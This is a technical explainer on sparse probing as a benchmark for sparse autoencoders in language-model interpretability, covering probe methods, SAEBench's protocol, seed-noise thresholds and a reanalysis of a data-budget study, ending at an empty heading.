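# Sparse probing as a test of interpretability features: single-feature, boolean and negative-control tasks

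## What is sparse probing, and what should it find in a good dictionary?

Sparse probing tests whether a concept, such as "this text is in French", can be read from a few units inside a neural network. A researcher runs the network on examples with and without the concept, records how strongly each unit responds, and fits a simple classifier on only a few of those units. If the classifier labels new examples correctly, those units contain information about the concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for the neurons of language models. Researchers have since used it to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few learned parts, reasoning that an SAE whose parts match real concepts should score well.

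### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Its state at one layer and one token is a vector of numbers, the activation. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, that vector has 768 entries. A single entry need not mean anything on its own. Most interpretability work assumes that the meaning sits in directions, that is, in particular combinations of entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum:

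$$x = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is the fixed direction of one feature, and $c_i$, which is usually zero, is the strength of that feature on the current token. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", partly because this definition allows for features no human has thought of. A concept, by contrast, is a property that a person has named and can label. Sparse probing starts from concepts, on the working assumption that at least some of them are also features.

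A network can represent far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions (768 in GPT-2 small), but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, on perpendicular axes. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

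Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature fires, its neighbours appear to fire faintly too. Rare features seldom fire together, so they interfere little with one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a similar trade-off, in which frequent or important features get cleaner directions and rare ones share. Superposition would also explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a widely accepted explanation. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious about their own result, writing that it is very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

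### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can try to learn the set from many activations. That is the job of an SAE. In the standard form, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, set out, it has two steps:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

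The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, whose entries are called latents. For each latent, the encoder compares $x$ with a template (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), and the function $\sigma$ sets weak matches to zero. The simplest choice of $\sigma$, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires when its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that fired (columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ make up the dictionary.

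Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises total latent activity, which drives most latents to zero on any one input. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the second term with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and zeroes the others. They trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Neither method uses labels, so the SAE is never explicitly trained to recognise French.

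An SAE can do well on its training objective without finding what researchers want. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE that uses exactly one latent per activation. Its directions could be so dense that every activation has its own latent. It would then reconstruct perfectly with maximal sparsity but find no structure. Showing that latents are meaningful therefore takes evidence beyond reconstruction and sparsity.

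### Two meanings of "readable"

A probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal state. The usual choice is logistic regression. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

and answers "yes" when $p$ exceeds one half. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from labelled training examples, and the probe's accuracy comes from examples held back. A dense probe may put a weight on every entry of $x$. A k-sparse probe works on the latents $z$ instead, with at most $k$ nonzero weights, and its accuracy on the held-back examples is the top-k accuracy.

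A dense probe tests whether a concept is linearly readable from the whole activation, while a k-sparse probe tests whether it is readable from a few latents. People often confuse these two claims. A toy case shows how much they can differ.

Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. At most one fires at a time, with strength 1. Two dictionaries, A and B, have three latents each. Dictionary A has the directions $d_1, d_2, d_3$. Dictionary B has the opposite directions, $-d_1, -d_2, -d_3$, and an encoder that doubles its values. The concept to detect is feature 2, and the dense probe uses the weights $w = d_2$.

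| What fires | Activation | Dense score for feature 2 | Latents in A | Latents in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| feature 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| feature 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| feature 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The dense probe classifies every example correctly with any threshold between 0 and 1. Both dictionaries also reconstruct every activation exactly; for feature 2, dictionary B adds $-d_1$ and $-d_3$, which equals $d_2$. One latent in dictionary A is enough to identify feature 2 without error, but no single latent in dictionary B is, because the two that fire on feature 2 each also fire on one other feature. If half the test examples contain feature 2 and the rest divide evenly among the other three rows, the best 1-sparse probe on B reaches 83 percent accuracy. A 2-sparse probe reaches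 100 percent, because the first and third latents sum to 2 only when feature 2 is on.

So the dense probe's result is a fact about the model and would be the same with no SAE in the room. The 1-sparse result depends on the dictionary, and here it separates a dictionary that found the features from one that found mixtures of them. (The toy also shows why features have to be rare for any of this to work. If all three fire at once, their directions cancel and the activation is identical to the one for "nothing".)

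For a single ReLU latent, the second claim implies the first, because "this latent is above a threshold" is itself a linear rule on the activation. The first does not imply the second, and Gurnee and colleagues found an example in a real model when they probed for falsehood using true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes on a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept climbing until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 percent on the best layer. They doubted that even this probe had found a feature for falsehood itself, and suspected it had detected some signal of surprise at an odd completion. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that probes on SAE latents did worse, averaged over datasets, than logistic regression on the activation.

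### The method on neurons

Gurnee and colleagues worked before SAEs were common, and they probed neurons, meaning the values in a layer just after its nonlinear function. That function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to align with single neurons. They studied seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons). Their labels covered more than 100 yes-or-no concepts in ten categories, including the language of parliamentary speeches, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, compound words, and the occupation of a person named in the text.

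Choosing the $k$ neurons is the hard part. One layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons, so there are about 1.4 billion possible sets of three, and finding the best set is NP-hard in general. Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods. The simplest, mean difference, scores each neuron by its average value on positive examples minus its average on negative ones, and keeps the top $k$. Others rank neurons by an F-statistic (how much the two classes differ relative to the spread within each) or by mutual information with the label. Another fits a dense probe with an $L_1$ penalty and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the provably best set, within a time limit. After each method, they fitted a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons.

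| Selection method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| $L_1$-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The scores are F1, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, averaged over models and concepts using the best layer each time. Among the serious methods, the one that needs the least compute does about as well as the one that needs the most. The low-compute method scores slightly lower at eight neurons, probably because it ranks neurons one at a time and can pick several that carry the same information. To test many values of $k$, the team instead used adaptive thresholding, which starts with a large set of neurons and repeatedly drops those with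 the smallest weights and refits.

In the random row, eight neurons drawn by chance reach 0.755, so a sparse probe can score fairly well without locating the feature. The pool may have been favourable, since the team first cut each layer down to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference. Still, a sparse probing score means little without a baseline to compare it with.

#### Precision, recall and the size of a concept

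F1 combines two quantities. Let TP be the number of true positives, FP the false positives and FN the false negatives:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gurnee and colleagues used precision and recall to diagnose mismatches between a unit and a concept. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens are French and 25 of those are nouns. A unit that fires only on the French nouns is narrower than the concept, with precision 1, recall 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. A unit that fires on all the French tokens and on 100 Italian ones is broader, with precision 0.5, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy doesn't show whether a unit is too narrow or too broad, and here it reverses the F1 ranking. The narrow unit gets 92.5 percent and the broad one 90 percent, the same as a unit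 that never fires. Accuracy is a fairer measure when the test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives.

Real neurons showed both patterns. In the largest model, one neuron the probe selected for passive verbs fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another, selected for verbs in general, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Each neuron responds to a category slightly different from the grammatical one, which doesn't make it defective.

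Low precision can also occur because the unit is polysemantic, which is why all the compound-word neurons in the study had higher recall than precision. Precision and recall both depend on which negatives the researcher chose. One neuron scored above 0.95 on "is the title of an arXiv paper", even though such titles made up less than half of what it fired on. The rest were section headings, which are so rare that a random sample of non-title tokens contains hardly any.

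#### Superposition in real models

Using these tools, the team found what they believed was the first example of neurons in superposition in a full language model. Three neurons in an early layer fired on the phrase "social security" but mostly not on either word in other contexts. Each also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

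The early layers' weights and biases gave indirect evidence that features were tightly packed. If $n$ mutually exclusive features sit evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$, a ReLU layer can recover each one exactly, provided that $\alpha^2(1 - \cos(2\pi/n)) = 1$ and the bias equals $-\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)$. Five features need a radius of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, while a hundred need about 22.5 and −506. Tight packing should therefore produce large weights and strongly negative biases. The early layers had both, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

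In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the model's prediction loss on French by 8 percent and hardly changed its loss on other languages. Doing the same in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised loss on French by only 0.2 percent.

### From neurons to latents

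Near the end of their paper Gurnee and colleagues suggested that a large library of labelled probing datasets could help to evaluate the next generation of unsupervised methods. Gao and colleagues did something close to this a year later. They assembled 61 yes-or-no datasets on properties that a good SAE should arguably have discovered, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset they fitted a separate one-input logistic probe on every latent and kept the best:

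$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log s(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log(1 - s(w z_i + b))\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $s$ is the logistic function defined earlier. The quantity is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. Gao and colleagues describe this method as the earlier one with $k$ fixed at 1 and latents in place of neurons. Trying every latent also removes the problem of selecting which ones to probe.

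The measure used each latent's value *before* the step that sets weak matches to zero. At that stage a latent is a linear function of the activation, so the measure tests whether any of the encoder's templates points in a direction that can be used to detect the concept. It does not test whether the latent fires when the concept is present.

On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally scored better, and TopK dictionaries generally beat ReLU ones. Both did much better than the raw activation entries. On GPT-4, the score improved during the dictionary's training, which uses no labels, and this is perhaps the best evidence that the score measures something real. The gain from size is harder to interpret, because a larger dictionary also gives the search more candidates to choose from. Gao and colleagues called the measure quite noisy and said its major limitation is that it relies on strong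 assumptions about which features are natural.

The benchmark suite SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) uses k-sparse probing, with $k$ free to vary, as one of its standard scores for comparing SAEs. A high score at small $k$ is usually taken to mean that concepts correspond to small numbers of latents (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

If a concept coincides with one feature, a probe on a single latent from a good dictionary should do nearly as well as the dense probe, and adding latents should help little. If a concept is made of several features, accuracy should rise as $k$ increases towards the number of features. If only the dense probe can detect a concept, the SAE may have missed the feature, or the model may never have had a single feature for that concept, as could be true of falsehood in the Pythia models. These two cases look the same on a language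 model because, as Chanin points out, nobody knows what its true features are.

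## How is the benchmark run on language models, and how precise is its score?

The definition of top-k accuracy doesn't specify which texts to use, how to turn a whole text into one set of latent values, or how to choose the latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) fixed these choices so that researchers could compare scores across SAEs. A year later, Chanin measured how much the scores vary for the same SAE and how well they distinguish one SAE from another.

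### From labelled text to a score

The texts come from five public datasets: short biographies labelled with a profession, Amazon reviews labelled with product category and sentiment, European Parliament text in several languages, source code from GitHub, and news articles labelled with a topic. Each class becomes a yes-or-no task (such as "is this person a doctor?") against the other classes in its group. The 35 tasks each have 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

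1. It cuts each text to 128 tokens, runs the language model, and records the activation at one layer for every token. (For source code it first drops the opening 150 characters, a crude way to avoid licence headers.)
2. It passes every activation through the SAE's encoder, which gives a value $z_{i,t}$ for latent $i$ at token $t$.
3. It averages each latent over the $T$ tokens of the text, leaving out padding and the markers for the start and end of a text: $\bar z_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_{i,t}$.
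4. It ranks the latents by mean difference (positive examples against negative ones) and keeps the top $k$.
5. It fits a logistic regression on those $k$ averages and measures its accuracy on the test examples.

The published score is the average accuracy over tasks, at $k$ = 1, 2 and 5. Karvonen and colleagues focused on $k$ = 1, because a concept is easiest for a person to interpret when it maps to a single latent.

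Step 3 means the benchmark tests whole texts, not individual tokens. A latent that fires with strength 10 on one token in a hundred has the same average as one that fires with strength 0.1 on all of them, so the probe receives the same input in both cases. Karvonen and colleagues also tried the maximum over tokens, but kept the mean because its accuracy was slightly higher.

The mean difference used in step 4 ignores how much a latent varies within each class, and this matters most at $k$ = 1. Suppose latent A averages 3 on positives and 2 on negatives, with a spread of 5 in both classes, while latent B averages 0.5 on positives and 0 on negatives and hardly varies. Latent A ranks higher, although latent B alone would classify almost perfectly. The $k$ = 1 score is the accuracy of the latent with the largest mean difference, which may not be the most accurate one in the dictionary. Gao and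 colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a probe to every latent, but Karvonen and colleagues accepted it because mean difference is simple and had worked well on neurons.

The same procedure on single entries of the raw activation scores 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Every SAE in the SAEBench collection scored significantly higher. But the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range, so the precision of each score matters a good deal. Karvonen and colleagues wrote that sparse probing distinguished only to a limited extent between architectures, widths and sparsities.

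### The variant with 113 tasks

SAEBench later gained another version of the test, called sae-probes, which builds on the study by Kantamneni and Engels. It has 113 yes-or-no tasks and a different way of fitting the probe. Instead of minimising the classification error alone, it minimises

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on the $j$-th chosen latent. A larger $\alpha$ pushes weights towards zero, which guards against fitting accidents of the training sample. Cross-validation sets $\alpha$: the program holds back part of the training data, fits the probe on the rest with several values of $\alpha$, repeats this with other parts held back, and keeps the value that predicts the held-back parts best. Chanin argues that this makes the score less sensitive to the details of probe training, and that the larger number of tasks reduces the noise from the choice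 of datasets.

The contrast in size is smaller than it first looks. Chanin describes the default version as having 5 datasets against 113, but the five datasets produce 35 tasks, so the like-for-like ratio is about three to one. An appendix to the audit also mentions "8 default datasets". That number probably counts subsets, since Karvonen and colleagues drew several groups of classes from some of the datasets, and one of the files that Chanin lists is "class set 1" of the biographies. (The figure 116, which appears once in the audit's summary table, seems to be the range $k$ = 1–16 with its dash missing. The number of sae-probes tasks is 113 everywhere else.)

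### What happens on a rerun

Karvonen and colleagues required all their metrics to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed achieves this in the narrow sense that rerunning the same program returns the same number. It doesn't show how much that number depends on the seed.

To measure the score's precision, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, with a different seed each time. The SAE has 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Its input is the activation after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin turned off activation caching so that no run could reuse another's data. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores is measurement noise.

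The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five runs. Its last three columns give the smallest difference between two SAEs that can be distinguished from this noise, using one, three or five seeds per SAE.

| Version | k | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Default | 2 | 0.773 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
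| Default | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes | 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| sae-probes | 2 | 0.780 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| sae-probes | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

At $k$ = 1 the default score is roughly eight or nine times as noisy as the sae-probes score. The number of tasks cannot explain all of this. If the errors on different tasks were independent and equally large, averaging over 113 tasks instead of 35 would reduce the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{113/35}$, or 1.8. Even if errors on tasks from the same dataset were perfectly correlated, so that the default version effectively had only five tasks, the factor would be 4.8. The penalty is also an unlikely explanation, since a probe on one latent has only one weight to shrink.

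A plausible cause is the choice of latent. When two latents have almost the same mean difference, a new sample of texts can reverse their ranking. This replaces the probe's only input at $k$ = 1, but would replace only one of five at $k$ = 5. The default score's variation does fall as $k$ grows, from 0.009 to 0.003, and at $k$ = 5 the variation is nearly the same for both versions.

Chanin repeated the experiment on three other public SAEs. At $k$ = 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 for the default version and 0.001 for sae-probes on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, 0.006 and 0.001 on an SAE for GPT-2 small, and 0.003 for both on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta. Including the SAE from the first experiment, sae-probes varied less on three of the four.

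### The smallest difference worth reading

The thresholds in the table follow from a standard argument. Suppose two SAEs are equally good by this measure, and a researcher evaluates each once. Each score is the true value plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, so the difference $\Delta$ between the scores has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$.

If $\sigma$ were known, $\Delta$ would stay within $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\,\sigma$ of zero 95 percent of the time. But Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs, and five runs determine a standard deviation poorly: the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. The remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value of Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails when the estimate rests on few runs. With five runs there are four degrees of freedom, and the value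 is 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For the default score at $k$ = 1, this gives a threshold of 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, and for sae-probes 3.93 × 0.001 = 0.004. If one SAE scores 0.74 and another 0.72 on single runs of the default test, the gap of 0.02 is not evidence that the first is better or that the two are equal. About one in twenty comparisons between equally good SAEs will still produce a gap above the threshold.

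Averaging over several seeds shrinks the threshold. With $S$ seeds for each SAE, Chanin gives the formula

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s \times \sqrt{2/S}$$

Chanin then puts the result at roughly $1.6s$ for three seeds and $1.0s$ for five, but his formula gives $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. The table uses the values from the formula. With three seeds each, for example, a gap of 0.017 on the default test at $k$ = 1 would pass using his rounded figure but fail using his formula.

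In the audit's data, averaging over five seeds makes a small difference between two SAEs detectable. On the default test at $k$ = 1, the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756 and the one with 65,000 averaged 0.722. With one run of each, this gap of 0.034 would fall just short of the threshold. With five seeds it is far above the threshold, so the smaller dictionary does score higher on these 35 tasks. On sae-probes, however, both SAEs averaged 0.763. Both results are repeatable, but each measures performance on its own set of concepts, and reseeding can't show which set better represents the dictionary as a whole.

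Chanin derived the thresholds from one SAE and advises recomputing them for others. On the default test at $k$ = 1, the single-seed thresholds for the four SAEs he reseeded range from 0.012 to 0.035. The thresholds are also calculated for two evaluations with independent seeds. If a researcher evaluates both SAEs with the same seed, and so on the same texts, they may share some of the error. The shared error would cancel out in the comparison, making the threshold too strict.

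### Telling different architectures apart

Reseed noise is the error in measuring one finished SAE. Researchers usually want to know something more general, such as whether a new training method produces better SAEs. Chanin tested this by training SAEs and scoring them at intervals during training.

Chanin first trained four very different SAEs. Two are BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of latents firing can vary from token to token around a fixed average. The other two are Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and the full set of 32,768 must each reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages the early latents to capture general features and leaves the details to later ones. One SAE of each type has an average of 50 latents firing, and the other has an average of 100. He trained all four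 on layer 12 activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 1.5 billion tokens, and saved 28 snapshots of each.

A useful score should differ between these SAEs by more than it jumps from one snapshot to the next. Chanin measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{spread of the four SAEs' average scores}}{\text{spread of the snapshots around each SAE's own trend}}$$

Both spreads are standard deviations, calculated without the first 100 million tokens of training. The trend is a fitted quadratic curve, so steady improvement doesn't count as noise. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than the noise, and Chanin considers a ratio of 2 comfortable.

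For sae-probes the ratio lay between 5.4 and 6.6, depending on $k$. The default version reached 4.2 at $k$ = 1 and fell to 2.8 at $k$ = 10. Reconstruction error, which needs no labels or probes, reached 14.2. Both versions of sparse probing also rose throughout training for all four SAEs, as a measure of quality should. (Two other SAEBench metrics fell during training at some settings.)

So both versions can separate SAEs that are clearly different. But the ratio somewhat overstates how well they do this, because Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once. If a BatchTopK SAE happened to get a lucky start, that luck counts as a difference between architectures. He judged the four SAEs different enough that one run of each was sufficient, and each additional run would have taken about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

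### Telling near-identical variants apart

Most research on SAEs compares much more similar SAEs, such as ones with the same architecture and one setting changed. Chanin's other experiment imitates this with Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in $n$, the number of smaller dictionary sizes that the training program draws at random at each step. He trained variants with $n$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 from three random seeds each, for a total of 12 training runs of 300 million tokens each. Each run contributed nine snapshots after a warm-up period, so every metric had 108 scores.

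With repeated runs it is possible to split the variation in a score into three parts. $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the average scores of the four variants, and it is the signal. $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training runs of the same variant. $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ is the variance within a single run. The share of the variation that comes from the setting under study is then

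$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Default, k = 5 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Default, k = 10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

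On the default test at $k$ = 1, the setting a researcher would be tuning accounts for 5 percent of the variation, and the random seed of the training run accounts for 71 percent. This differs from reseed noise because the 12 dictionaries are different objects, and the default score may be measuring real differences between them that arose by chance in training. On the same 12 dictionaries, the seed accounts for 8 percent of the variation in the sae-probes score, so chance in training seems to affect the particular concepts in the default tasks more than the quality of the whole dictionary.

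Chanin simulated pure noise with the same layout and found that the variant share exceeded 0.05 in about a fifth of trials and 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand. By that standard, sae-probes shows a signal at $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 5, and the default test shows none at $k$ = 1. However, the simulation treats every snapshot as independent, when each run supplies nine snapshots that share its random variation. A stricter check compares the variance between variants with the variance between seeds. If $n$ made no difference, the first should be about a third of the second, since each variant's average covers three runs. At $k$ = 1, the variant share would then be about 0.03 for sae-probes and 0.24 for the default test, while the observed shares are 0.27 and 0.05. The stricter check therefore gives the same result as the simulation for both tests at $k$ = 1.

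Even sae-probes is less reliable here than these numbers suggest. Its variant share is 0.15 at $k$ = 2, 0.14 at $k$ = 10 and 0.17 at $k$ = 16, all of which Chanin counts as weak evidence. There is no obvious reason why a real effect would be clear with one latent, weak with two and clear again with five. It is more likely that three seeds are too few to estimate the shares precisely, as Chanin cautions.

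On the default test at $k$ = 1, a different variant came first with each of the three training seeds. That alone proves little, since winners drawn at random would all differ 38 percent of the time. On sae-probes at $k$ = 5, the variant with $n$ = 2 came first with all three seeds. The variant with $n$ = 1 had the lowest reconstruction error with all three, so which variant ranks best depends on which of these two measures is used.

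Chanin also compared the rankings that different metrics give to the same SAEs. The average Spearman correlation was +0.44 across the four very different SAEs and +0.08 across the Matryoshka variants. His most striking example is the default test, whose rankings of the Matryoshka variants at $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 10 have a correlation of −0.4. This is weak evidence of a contradiction inside the benchmark, because it rests on four SAEs from one training seed. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, and nine of those have a correlation of −0.4 or lower with any fixed ranking, so chance alone would produce a result at least this low more than a third of the time. The two settings still disagree on this set of SAEs, so a researcher who reports only one value of $k$ cannot assume that another would have given the same ranking.

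### The thresholds applied to a recent paper

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. Many of their SAEs took activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, as in the audit. They used the default test at $k$ = 1, the noisiest version in the table above. They concluded that sparse probing accuracy was "broadly consistent" across token budgets, with the smaller budgets sometimes scoring higher.

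Their standard ReLU SAEs trained on randomly sampled data allow 36 comparisons with a reference (six sparsity settings at each of two dictionary sizes, with three budgets each). Among the 18 comparisons at 65,000 latents, the largest gap is 0.032, so none reaches the threshold of 0.035. Among the 18 at 16,000 latents, six exceed 0.035, all in favour of more data. With the threshold of 0.016 from Chanin's own 16,000-latent SAE, the count rises to ten, so the verdict in four cases depends on which SAE supplied the noise estimate.

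The six gaps are also not independent evidence. Three of them come from the sparsest setting, where the SAEs with small budgets scored 0.761, 0.762 and 0.764 and the reference scored 0.806. All three are measured against that one reference score, so if it came out high by luck, all three gaps are too large.

The averages over 12 pairs of SAEs are more informative because independent errors partly cancel. The threshold for the average gap is therefore 0.035 divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or 0.010. Ghosh and colleagues also ran paired t-tests, which compare the average gap with how much the gaps vary from pair to pair. In the table, a positive gap means that the SAE trained on 500 million tokens scored higher.

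| SAE type | Smaller budget | Average gap | Reseed threshold | p-value of paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 12 pairs | 5 million | +0.018 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ReLU, 12 pairs | 25 million | +0.016 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| ReLU, 12 pairs | 50 million | +0.004 | 0.010 | 0.363 |
| BatchTopK, 4 pairs | 5 million | −0.022 | 0.018 | 0.355 |
| BatchTopK, 4 pairs | 25 million | −0.036 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
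| BatchTopK, 4 pairs | 50 million | −0.006 | 0.018 | 0.769 |

The two methods agree for ReLU SAEs. Training on 5 or 25 million tokens lowers accuracy by a little under two percentage points, and training on 50 million causes no detectable loss. The effect is real but small enough for "broadly consistent" to be a fair description.

For BatchTopK SAEs at 5 million tokens, the average gap is larger than reseeding would explain, but the paired test shows nothing unusual because the individual gaps vary so much. They range from +0.033 to −0.062, a much wider spread than reseed noise of 0.009 per score would normally produce. Something other than the choice of test texts is affecting these scores, and random variation between training runs is an obvious candidate given Chanin's results with Matryoshka SAEs. Each entry in the tables of Ghosh and colleagues comes from one training run, so this variation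 can't be separated from the effect of the data. Repeating the training would help separate them, but adding evaluation seeds would not. In Chanin's experiment, a training run of 300 million tokens took about three hours on one H100.

Some gaps in the paper are too large for this imprecision to matter much. With 65,000 latents and the full 500 million tokens, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 804 scored 0.812, while a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of about 81 scored 0.731. That gap is more than twice the threshold. Karvonen and colleagues also found that ReLU SAEs of this size with an L0 above 200 did best at $k$ = 1, yet ReLU SAEs scored worse than other architectures on five of the eight SAEBench metrics. Their dictionaries may contain better single latents for these concepts, or having hundreds of latents active on every token may help a probe for reasons unrelated to finding the right features.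 Deciding between these explanations requires a model whose features are already known.

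## How can the benchmark be checked against features that are known?

The experiments on language models tested whether sparse probing scores are repeatable and whether they distinguish between SAEs. A score could pass both tests without measuring quality. Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass. For example, the average value of the latents that fire hardly changes between runs and may well differ between architectures, but it would be a poor reason to prefer one SAE over another.

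Validating the score requires an independent measure of quality, which nobody has for language models because their true features aren't known. Karvonen and colleagues say this is why the field resorted to measuring sparsity. For the same reason, Kantamneni and Engels tested SAEs on practical tasks instead in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

Researchers have used partial substitutes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary by hand for one task in GPT-2 small, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three attributes describe every such sentence: the name to fill in, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names appear. They computed one direction for each value of each attribute, so that an activation is roughly the average activation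 plus three of these directions. Such a dictionary can serve as a reference for SAEs, but Makelov and colleagues warn that the comparison might overlook a useful SAE that divides the task up differently. Their method also relied on earlier research into how GPT-2 small solves this task. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated that step and extended the method to new tasks and to models as large as Gemma-2-2B. Other researchers have used models trained on chess or Othello, where the state of the board supplies the features. All of these references cover a narrow set of features chosen by people, so they provide little evidence about the thousands of other latents in a dictionary.

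### A model with known features

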